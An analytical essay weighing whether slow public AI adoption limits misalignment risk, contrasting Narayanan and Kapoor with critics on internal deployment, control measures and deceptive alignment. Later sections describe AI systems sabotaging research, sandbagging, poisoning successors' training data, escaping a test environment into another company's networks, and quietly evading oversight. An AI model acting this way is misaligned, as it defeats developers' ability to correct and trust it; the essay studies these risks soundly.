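# Whether slow public diffusion limits misalignment risk from frontier AI

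## The question and the terms it depends on

Researchers disagree about whether slow public adoption of AI limits the damage that a misaligned frontier system could do. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including those used only inside the company that developed them. A system is misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developer or user without an ill-intentioned person directing it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity, that it spreads over decades, and that slow adoption leaves time to find and fix systems that misbehave. Critics reply that the dangerous system may have almost no users. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025)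 expect the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that build them, possibly with permissions that no customer's version would have.

Much of this disagreement runs through the word "deployment", which covers several different things.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Kapoor belonged to the writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so the account is reasonably neutral. Developers first collect and filter data. In pre-training, they train a model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They then refine the model in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the rest. Next, they combine the model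 with other software, such as a chat interface, content filters and web access, to make a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built around several models. They then deploy the system, and afterwards monitor and update it. In practice the stages overlap, and developers go back and forth between training and testing.

For misalignment, the later part of this sequence needs to be divided into four stages. The first is evaluation, in which the developer and sometimes outside testers measure what the model can do and how it behaves. In internal use, the developer's employees use it in their work. In a limited release, selected customers or vetted groups get access. In a general release, anyone can use the model through a website or programming interface, or download its weights (the learned numbers that make it up), which the developer cannot then recall.

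These steps can be far apart. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public, according to Stix and colleagues, and Meta used a model-based tool called TestGen-LLM only on its own Instagram and Facebook software. The steps also need not happen in order, since internal use can begin before development ends. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

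A language model by itself only produces text. It acts on the world when surrounding software turns that text into commands, and developers add such software well before release. An AI agent is a model equipped with tools such as a browser, a computer interface and a memory, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. When developers train a model on programming tasks, they commonly run the code it writes to score it. Evaluators of agents give the model a computer to work on, and employees may let it edit the company's actual code. Whether its actions stay inside a test environment depends on how well the developer has sealed that environment, not on the date of public release.

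METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, warned in a post titled *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that an agent in internal use could try to sabotage research or copy its own weights off the company's hardware. This could even happen during training, and a test run just before release would not catch it. The post describes possibilities, but it does establish that a system can act before it is released.

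### Diffusion and internal deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people often group together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. Innovation is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption rises. For disruptive technologies, it may require changes to laws, social norms and the structure of firms.

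Suppose a software company builds a product that drafts discharge letters for hospitals. The underlying language model comes from invention, the product is an innovation, and one hospital's decision to buy it is adoption. Diffusion happens over the following years, as other hospitals buy the product, reorganize their record-keeping around it and work out with insurers who is responsible for a wrong letter. A company can make a product available to everyone in a day, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor, adoption also requires people to change their habits and workflows.

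A developer that uses a new model for its own research is hard to place in this scheme. It has adopted the model, but it is only one firm, so its use would barely show up in figures for adoption across the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor see benefits and risks "as arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". Their critics could accept that claim if using a model inside the company that developed it counts as deployment.

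A company's internal use of its own AI system counts as deployment, as the term is usually defined. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development. A tool is in development while engineers are still building it and it is not yet operational, and it is deployed once it performs tasks and generates value within the company.

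The word "exclusively" makes the definition too narrow, though. If a company uses a model to write training code for its successor and then sells access to that model, the internal deployment ends on the day of sale, even though the model keeps doing the same work inside the company. Charnock and colleagues avoid this by defining internally deployed models as those used for "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the developer's own research, development or infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can also use the model. Their definition suits the question of misalignment better because it depends on what the system does. The broadest workable definition is use inside the company that developed the system, often before public release or without it.

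Lawmakers have not settled how to regulate the internal use of AI systems. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), whether and how far the European Union's AI Act applies to such use remains an open question. Kwon and Casper find that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would allow enforcement only once a company releases a system externally. They also find that California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use but leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined.

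### Misalignment, accident and misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish misalignment from accidents and from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. A misaligned system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command didn't capture what the developer or user wanted, because it is hard to specify an objective completely and correctly. In one of their examples, a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Chatbots that produce toxic remarks are misaligned in an everyday sense, but the dispute about diffusion concerns advanced systems and catastrophic harm.

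*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), instead defines misalignment by what the system knows. A system is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and it makes a mistake when it does not know that its outputs would lead to such harm. The paper's example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. A misaligned system might give answers that it knows are wrong but that survive its overseers' scrutiny. The paper uses "know" very broadly, to cover biases that training has left in a model as well as deliberate deception.

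The two definitions can classify the paperclip robot differently. Narayanan and Kapoor would call it misaligned whether or not it knows that its owner would object to theft. Under DeepMind's definition, it is misaligned only if it in some sense knows this, and otherwise it has made a mistake. The difference affects any argument from gradual adoption. Shah and colleagues observe that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce risk where there is no adversary. A trial period in low-stakes work should therefore expose a robot that takes its orders too literally, but it is less obvious that a trial would expose a system that behaves well because it is being tested.

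No definition sorts every case cleanly. Shah and colleagues say their categories overlap. They give the hypothetical example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

### Five dimensions of deployment

Calling a system "widely deployed" or "not yet deployed" lumps together at least five quantities, each of which can rise without the others.

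**Breadth of adoption** is how many people, firms and institutions use a system and how much they use it. Autocorrect on mobile phones has great breadth, but it can do little harm beyond garbling a message. Public diffusion is growth in breadth outside the developing company.

**Access to systems and data** means the data an AI system can read and the other systems it can reach. An email assistant with a single user may be able to read that person's payslips, medical letters and password resets. In an AI company, the equivalents would be source code, training data, model weights and perhaps the tools staff use to monitor the system. Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that there was no public evidence on what companies' internal systems could reach.

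**Affordances** are the means by which a system can act: its tools, permissions, credentials, network access and computing power. Stix and colleagues borrow a more general definition, "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world". The email assistant gains affordances when its owner lets it send messages and pay bills. The boundary between affordances and access is blurred, since Stix and colleagues count permission to read as an affordance, along with permission to write and execute. The distinction is still useful because a system that can only read the company's code can leak it, while one that can also write and run code can change what the company builds next. Kwon and Casper note that the chatbot a company offers to customers has no way to run programs on the company's own machines or change its live software, whereas a research tool that staff use might do both,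 even if it relies on the same model. An outsider therefore learns little from the model's name. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tool integrations and the other systems it interacts with.

**Persistence** is how long a system can keep running and retain a goal or memory before someone resets it. A robot vacuum cleaner that stores a map of the house and resumes where it stopped yesterday has some persistence, while a chatbot that starts afresh with each conversation has very little. Developers sometimes restrict lasting memory in the versions they sell. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose whether their internal models generally work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days.

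**Number of copies** is how many instances of one model run at the same time. When a bank's automated telephone line answers three thousand callers at once, it may be running three thousand copies of a single model. This is different from breadth, because one customer with enough computing power can run a thousand copies, while a thousand occasional customers may need only a few in total. Hardware limits the number of copies, and frontier developers have a great deal of it. Copies can also work together. Kwon and Casper describe internal arrangements in which AI systems call on other AI systems with minimal human oversight, and warn that these can produce behaviour that no single system would show.

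### Two claims that are easily confused

The claim that AI diffuses slowly is separate from the claim that slow diffusion limits the harm misaligned frontier systems can do. People who argue over whether AI is a normal technology often conflate the two, and so treat evidence of slow diffusion as evidence about risk.

Researchers can test the claim about speed with surveys of firms and records of hours worked with AI. The claim about risk also requires that access, affordances, persistence and copies grow only as outside adoption grows, or at least not far ahead of it. If a developer can give its own system all four before the public can use it, the risk may be no smaller even if AI diffuses as slowly as electricity did. METR's post compares AI development with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys anything. The comparison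 assumes that an undeployed AI system could also do serious damage, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay nonetheless contains a case of each kind. In one, an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device misbehaves and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. The danger comes from how widely the agent is deployed, so slower diffusion would plainly help. In the other, a "relatively inconspicuous deployer" loses control of an agent, which escapes and copies itself. The outcome then depends on what the agent can reach, what it can do there and how long it can keep going, not on how widely it was deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor class this as a misalignment risk and consider the catastrophic version speculative. Slow diffusion could therefore limit the first risk without limiting the second.

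AI might also spread quickly even if slower diffusion would have made misaligned systems less dangerous. Figures showing rapid uptake would then refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about speed, but not their claim that slower diffusion reduces the risk.

Slow diffusion might reduce the risk in two ways. It might keep a flawed system away from anything important until its flaws have shown, or it might give banks, power companies and governments time to strengthen their defences. A developer can end the first protection early by deciding on its own to give its system access to something important. The second works only if the defenders learn in time what they must defend against, and internal deployment can make that harder. Systems on the market generate user reports, outside research and press coverage, as Kwon and Casper point out, but for systems used internally, the public and regulators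 depend largely on what the company chooses or is legally required to disclose.

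## The case that slow diffusion gives societies time

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They offer it as a worldview and as their idea of the median outcome, so they don't try to prove it or to answer every objection. By "normal" they do not mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They leave military AI out. The essay has no numbered steps, but the part that bears on misalignment comes down to five premises:

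1. The risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, and much less while developers are building it.
2. People, organisations and institutions change slowly, and this limits how fast AI diffuses.
3. Diffusion is slowest where mistakes cost the most, as in medicine or criminal justice.
4. Organisations give a system consequential work only after it has performed reliably in less important work.
5. Failures therefore come to light while the stakes are low, and people can shut the system down or redesign it.

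Slow diffusion alone does not guarantee that societies will have time. In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor insist that "deployment is not diffusion". If harm can begin at deployment, and a company can deploy a product in a day, then decades of gradual uptake do not guarantee any delay before the first harm. Their account therefore also relies on people habitually requiring evidence that a new system is reliable before using it for dangerous work. In the guide, they say that their economic argument depends on barriers to diffusion, while their safety argument depends mainly on people controlling AI systems without having to align them, which they think "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

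Narayanan and Kapoor intend the premise about deployment to hold even if AI speeds up its own development. Many of the limits on what a system can do come from the organisations that decide whether to use it and the laws that bind them, and a better technical design does not remove those limits. But in a footnote to the guide, they write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating cycle.

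### Evidence that consequential uses come late

The main evidence on high-stakes uses comes from a list of about 50 applications that Narayanan and Kapoor compiled with colleagues. In each, an organisation uses machine learning to predict what a person will do, or what will happen to them, and then makes a decision about them. A court may predict whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, or a child protection agency whether a parent will mistreat a child. Narayanan and Kapoor report that most of these applications use decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables. They found few uses of more complex methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and none of transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. They conclude that diffusion in these fields trails innovation by decades. Safety is a major reason,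 because testers cannot easily foresee every situation that a complicated model will meet.

Their example of what can go wrong is a tool from Epic, a medical records software company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That information was available during testing but would not exist when a hospital needed the prediction.

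This is a good reason for hospitals to be slow to trust such tools, but poor evidence that failures surface while the stakes are low, because this one surfaced when the model was already being used on patients. Wong and colleagues, in a 2021 study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, called the model "widely implemented" in their title, so many hospitals were already using it when they tested it. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe two failures of generative AI that developers' tests missed. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, and Google had apparently never tried its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Neither application was highly consequential, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to luck.

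Their model for diffusion in general is the electrification of factories. Citing the economic historian Paul David, they note that the productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Similarly, a study of US adults found that 40% used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This history is good evidence that a technology can take decades to change an economy. It is weaker evidence about misalignment, because an AI system, unlike a dynamo, might act on its own while people are still working out how to use it.

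Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because they act in the world and can kill people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and the data from those drives improved the software. That loop took more than two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor call this problem the "capability-reliability gap", meaning that a system may be able to do a task but still fail too often for anyone to depend on it. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, they have since helped write a paper that recommends measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy.

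Narayanan and Kapoor cite the self-driving car industry as evidence that carelessness about safety is bad for business. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause these commercial failures. However, the comparison covers only four companies, and they concede that it isn't yet clear how much aggressive deployment will eventually hurt the fourth, Tesla.

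*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, so cautious institutions such as courts and hospitals are the wrong places to look. It is a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but one of its doctors can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that most uses of AI in medicine are mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes, and that doctors know the difference between asking for a second opinion and handing over a decision. They are probably right about most doctors. But a doctor who consults a chatbot privately skips the procurement, testing and training through which a hospital would have judged it, and gradual trust depends on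 somebody doing that evaluation.

### The robot sent to buy paperclips

Narayanan and Kapoor use the idea that systems must earn trust to answer a thought experiment about an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the thought experiment, the system works out that power and resources would help, acquires them, and eventually turns everything into paperclips, including what humans need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give a system with so little common sense the chance to do this. In their example, if a robot sent to the store for paperclips took the order too literally and stole them, its owner would shut it down at once and its developer would redesign it. It would therefore never reach a job in which the same literalism could cause a disaster. They regard this as a fundamental feature of how organisations adopt technology.

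The reasoning works well for flaws that show up often. If the robot does something plainly unacceptable on one errand in 20, it has only about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of completing 100 errands without a lapse, so almost any owner would find out. If the flaw appears on one errand in 10,000, the robot has a 99% chance of a clean record after 100 errands, and the owner has learned very little. Slow promotion helps with rare flaws to the extent that it keeps a system in minor work for longer, because more of its failures then happen there.

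The example also assumes that somebody will notice the theft, connect it to the robot, and be willing and able to switch the robot off. It assumes that the errand resembles the later, more important work closely enough for the same flaw to show in both, and that the owner adds responsibilities in steps, because otherwise there is no trial period to learn from.

People do not always notice when a product causes harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own discussion of social media shows. When a vehicle crashes, investigators can usually tell whether the vehicle was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. But researchers still dispute which social harms come from recommendation algorithms, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Gradual trust should work much better for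 the first kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason to doubt that a literal-minded system would get far. Using reinforcement learning to maximise a single score over a long period often produces absurd results. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle the same area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. They expect agents of this design to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world settings.

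A recent episode partly fits their account, because a flaw surfaced in a demonstration project and the developer responded. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, examined the claim with three colleagues. Google had disclosed that the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, and that its team then added anti-cheating measures and ran the task again. But Google did not release the code or the logs, so outsiders could not check whether the agents in the final run had copied existing code. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues also took the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. An owner who checks on a system only at the end of such a period has fewer chances to catch a failure early.

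Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription. If a company gives an untried model wide access to its systems, the prediction that models will have to earn trust first is wrong for that company, but the advice to make them earn it is as good as before.

### From capability to power to loss of control

Earned trust is part of a broader strategy for keeping people in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of losing control in two steps. Growing capability gives an AI system power, meaning the ability to change its environment, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely, so people have to prevent one of these steps. Those who expect superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, tend to doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power. They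 therefore concentrate on alignment, so that a powerful system would not act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to keep capable systems from gaining that much power.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. Auditors check how well the agent does what the company wants, before it goes into use and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software checks payments as they happen and alerts a person when something looks wrong. Under the cybersecurity principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the access its task requires, so it can draw on one account and cannot open personnel files. A circuit breaker halts all payments if the day's total passes a limit. A fail-safe stops the agent from paying anyone if it malfunctions. The company might also hold each payment for a day so that someone can reverse it.

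Narayanan and Kapoor recommend all these kinds of control, and engineers already use most of them for ordinary software. They add newer ideas from AI safety research, such as having simpler and more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. They do not want a person to approve every action, because they think that in most settings the person would approve actions without properly checking them, or a less safe competitor would win because it could work faster.

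These controls limit what an agent can access and do. They do not depend on how many other companies use the same agent, and they would be just as useful if AI spread quickly. Slow diffusion helps mainly by giving companies more time to install them and learn which ones work.

The company that develops a model needs such controls too. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list measures they oppose for centralising control over AI. One is the development of "AI organizations", in which many agents work under the developer's control, alongside ordinary organisations instead of inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that measures of this kind could increase the autonomy, organisational ability and resources of AI systems, and therefore their power. By their reasoning, a developer could make an AI system more powerful without gaining any outside users.

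They expect companies to apply controls mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. They want regulation to support this. Yet they also call it an "ever-present temptation" to let AI complete larger tasks from start to finish with less human involvement, and they rely on the resulting risks to discourage companies from going too far. That should work where the company itself bears the losses from a failure. In their own historical examples of mines, steamboats and garment factories, companies didn't bear those losses, and they competed by neglecting safety until regulation penalized them for it.

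The AI Futures Project accepts that control is useful while AI is close to human level, but expects it to fail against much stronger systems. It compares the problem to that of intelligence agencies, which have good computer security but still have to worry about whether their own employees are foreign spies. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI, including at persuading people to act against their own interests. They say that the control problem is far more tractable if they are right. If they are wrong, control becomes much less reliable, however slowly AI spreads.

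### A system that behaves well until it has power

The paperclip robot fails early because it does not hide its flaw. Deceptive alignment is the harder case, in which a system appears aligned during evaluation or early use but starts to do harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", which developers should address before release and throughout deployment, and they point out that safety evaluations of powerful models already test for it. Developers can also examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception. If all of that fails, financial controls, safety regulations and human oversight of consequential decisions could still prevent a catastrophe.

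A good record on minor tasks does not help to identify a deceptive system that behaves well in order to win promotion. Suppose an aligned robot and a deceptive one each complete 99% of their errands acceptably. Each success is then equally likely from either robot. By Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate, even a thousand successes should not change the owner's estimate of which robot it is. An organisation that promotes systems on their record would promote both, and it might even prefer the deceptive robot if it takes more care when watched.

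Promoting a deceptive system gradually could still expose it indirectly. The system has to tell trials from real opportunities and judge when it has enough power to act, and each new stage is another chance to make a mistake. Researchers also gain time to find signs of deception in its internal workings. But these benefits depend on continued scrutiny, which people tend to relax when a system has done well for years.

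In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor took a position that relies much less on a system's record, in a joint statement with several people who wrote *AI 2027*. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, was published in Asterisk. Both sides expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current trajectory, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations". They advise people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not to give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also say that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, and their extreme examples are data centres, technology companies and nuclear weapons.

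That advice does cover deceptive systems, because it means withholding dangerous power even from systems with spotless records. It also limits how much trust a system can earn. An AI system might work its way up to paying invoices or answering patients' questions, but a long record of doing so would not qualify it for a position from which it could cause a catastrophe. The 2025 essay presented gradual promotion as something organisations do anyway, whereas the joint statement calls for restraint that developers have to choose. They face that choice as soon as they start using a system internally.

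The signatories still disagree about what happens later. According to Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor expect other control mechanisms to help manage AI even where alignment falls short. The AI 2027 team agrees for weaker systems but thinks these mechanisms will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The team also accepts that people might one day give important responsibilities to systems whose alignment or control has been rigorously checked, though nobody is close to that level of assurance.

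### Catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By speculative, they mean that people do not know whether the risk's true probability is zero and could find out through research. In early 2025, for example, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. Without intervention, the asteroid was either going to hit or going to miss, and the 2% reflected the limits of the astronomers' measurements. Further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecast of a 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade instead mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, so more observation is unlikely to settle it. They consider the paperclip scenario speculative because it rests on assumptions about AI systems that may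 or may not be true.

The AI Futures Project objects that the distinction is incoherent. Someone with complete knowledge of the future would put the probability of a nuclear war at either 0% or 100% too. Actual forecasters disagree widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and elsewhere two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in one. In both cases, unknown facts could decide the outcome, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. The AI Futures Project admits that AI is harder to forecast, but regards this as a difference of degree.

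It adds that even a coherent version of the category would mislead people. In early March 2020, some commentators thought the new coronavirus would probably not become a catastrophe, because that outcome depended on unconfirmed assumptions. The AI Futures Project argues that people should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for certainty, and that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it didn't exist.

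The objection succeeds against anyone who uses "speculative" to mean "safe to ignore", but it is less clear that Narayanan and Kapoor do so. The AI Futures Project says that they never explicitly recommend neglecting these risks, and that it is inferring the recommendation. In their own example, astronomers responded to the asteroid YR4 by measuring it more carefully, which suggests that they do not think speculative risks should be ignored. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay likewise recommends that governments fund research on AI risks, monitor failures and build early warning systems. But it rejects policy based on numerical probabilities of catastrophe, on the ground that there is no set of similar past events and no precise model from which to calculate them.

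If research can resolve the uncertainty, new evidence should change the assessment. Both sides have already settled one of the assumptions in their joint statement, where they agree that today's systems are misaligned and that tests often miss it. They have not settled whether such a system could gain enough power for its misalignment to become catastrophic.

### The escaping agent and the reply to Derek Thompson

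An agent that breaks out of its owner's systems doesn't have to wait, as the robot does, for its owner to give it more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this possibility while explaining why their optimism about accidents might be misplaced. They class it as misalignment and leave it to their discussion of that subject, which doesn't work through an escape step by step. The most relevant part of that discussion is their reliance on downstream defences, including better cybersecurity and stronger protection for critical infrastructure.

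Kapoor and Narayanan came closer to the problem in May 2026, in an exchange about misuse with the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had accepted their view that AI would change the labour market slowly, but not their view of its risks. He pointed to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and argued that AI has dangers its own developers do not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter that their argument about jobs depends on the speed of diffusion, while their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. An attacker, they wrote, "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

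They do not extend this to misaligned agents, but much of the reasoning carries over. An attacker can skip adoption because breaking into a hospital's computers does not require the hospital to buy or test anything or retrain its staff. The same is true of an agent that breaks in on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued in 2025 that the downstream defences against misuse would protect against misalignment. If so, the success of those defences in both cases depends much more on how well they withstand an attack than on how many organisations have adopted AI. The 2026 reply acknowledges that these defences are uneven. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended and face real risk, and AI might temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

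A misaligned agent is easier to defend against than a human attacker in one respect. It needs somebody to run it, whereas the attacker already has a computer and is free to use it. At least one organisation therefore has to adopt the agent, and can apply monitoring and least privilege before anything goes wrong. Until the agent copies itself elsewhere, that organisation can also switch off the hardware it depends on. However, the organisation may be the developer, which can start using its own model without any of the delays that slow adoption elsewhere.

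The reply predates a case that makes the comparison less hypothetical. *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, discusses OpenAI agents that exploited vulnerabilities in the company's internal testing environment. They reached the internet and then the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's knowledge or approval. Hugging Face had not chosen to give these agents access, so caution about adopting AI could not have kept them out. However, the agents did not copy themselves elsewhere, and their weights continued to run on computers that OpenAI controlled.

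## The case that access and copies matter more than adoption

The AI Futures Project expects aggressive adopters to set the pace, and it thinks the most important of these are the AI companies, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. On this view, the risk could be high even if hospitals, schools and courts made almost no use of advanced AI.

The AI companies matter most because they can use AI to build better AI. The AI Futures Project argues that worries about the speed of diffusion "lose most of their force" inside these companies. They face little regulation, their staff are skilled at using AI, and nothing in particular stops them from working with their newest models. Unlike a hospital buying software, a developer already owns its model and employs the people who understand it best. Its research consists largely of code and experiments on computers,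 so using AI for that work doesn't require rebuilding anything on the scale of a factory.

Unreliability is still an obstacle, since an agent that keeps breaking the training code slows its developer down too. But most mistakes in AI research waste some computing time and a few hours of an engineer's work, whereas a mistake about sepsis can kill a patient, so a developer can reasonably accept an agent that a hospital would reject. The harm from ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to the harm from misalignment, however. A company may give an agent wide access to its code because errors there usually do little harm, and the same access would let a misaligned agent do much more.

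Stix and colleagues give further reasons to expect weaker protections inside a company. Developers make their products safe partly to attract customers and protect their reputations, and both motives are weaker for internal use. Safeguards also tend to reduce what a model can do, so a company has some reason to loosen them for its own staff. Researchers already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, even harmful ones, and which companies do not offer to the public. Stix and colleagues admit they are speculating about internal systems. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that competition can make even companies that care about safety less cautious. If a company's leaders believe the first developer to reach superintelligence must be a responsible one, they may accept more errors to get there sooner.

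The evidence about government and the military is thinner. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025. Neither figure shows what the AI systems can access or do. An official who asks a chatbot to shorten a memo every morning counts as a frequent user, but the chatbot has access only to the memo. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI already has consequential access, because the US armed forces use it widely and the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's frontier model for "all lawful purposes", but a request does not establish access. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their essay, so rapid military adoption would show that their argument is incomplete more than that it is wrong.

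### Routes to harm that need no public release

Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them, because the main danger is to the customer. METR argues that this approach suits AI only if most of the risk comes from malicious users or mass adoption. In its view, a company can also endanger the public by using a powerful model internally, or merely by possessing one. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, if not earlier. Together, METR and Stix and colleagues describe four routes to harm that require no outside users, though each depends on a particular kind of access.

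A misaligned system could sabotage its developer's research if it can write or review research code, run experiments or report their results, as any AI system working as a researcher would. If the company asked it to test a new method for detecting deception in AI models, it could introduce a subtle bug that makes a working method appear to fail. It could also do all its safety research slightly worse than it is able to, which would be harder to notice. Anthropic listed both possibilities in its February 2026 risk report, as "targeted sabotage" and "diffuse sandbagging". The harm would come later, if the company relied on safety methods that don't work. Researchers who repeat the important experiments might catch the problem before then.

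A system that helps build the next model could also leave that model misaligned. It would need access to the training data, the training code or the tests, but again no outside users. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent with an employee's permissions sabotages the evaluation of its successor. The developer then does not notice that the successor is misaligned and uses it for research with too few safeguards. Anthropic's list includes a model poisoning the training data of future models or hiding backdoors in code to help those models. Passing on a particular goal would be harder than leaving some flaw in place, because developers cannot yet reliably train a model to have the goals they choose, and a misaligned model might be no better at it.

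Stix and colleagues expect each round of this process to get shorter as AI takes over more of the research. They start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to a third every year. They imagine an AI system that raises this yearly improvement from threefold to ninefold. The company would then make a year's worth of progress in six months, since 9^0.5 = 3. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but the company would move only twice as fast. The ninefold figure is an assumption, and the calculation doesn't account for whether the company has enough chips for the extra experiments. Still, the example shows why human reviewers might have less time to examine each new model.

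One of their hypothetical examples also bears on the idea that systems must earn trust. A company tells an AI system to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training by two thirds, so the developers give it more resources and let it manage larger parts of the work. It then runs into lengthy ethics reviews, legal questions and people who disagree about its objectives. It quietly works around some of these obstacles, the research goes faster, and the success reinforces the behaviour. Eventually it routinely seeks resources and avoids oversight. The developers do much of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, since they see good work and gradually give the system more responsibility. But this all happens inside one company, so slow adoption elsewhere gives them no extra time to notice the problem.

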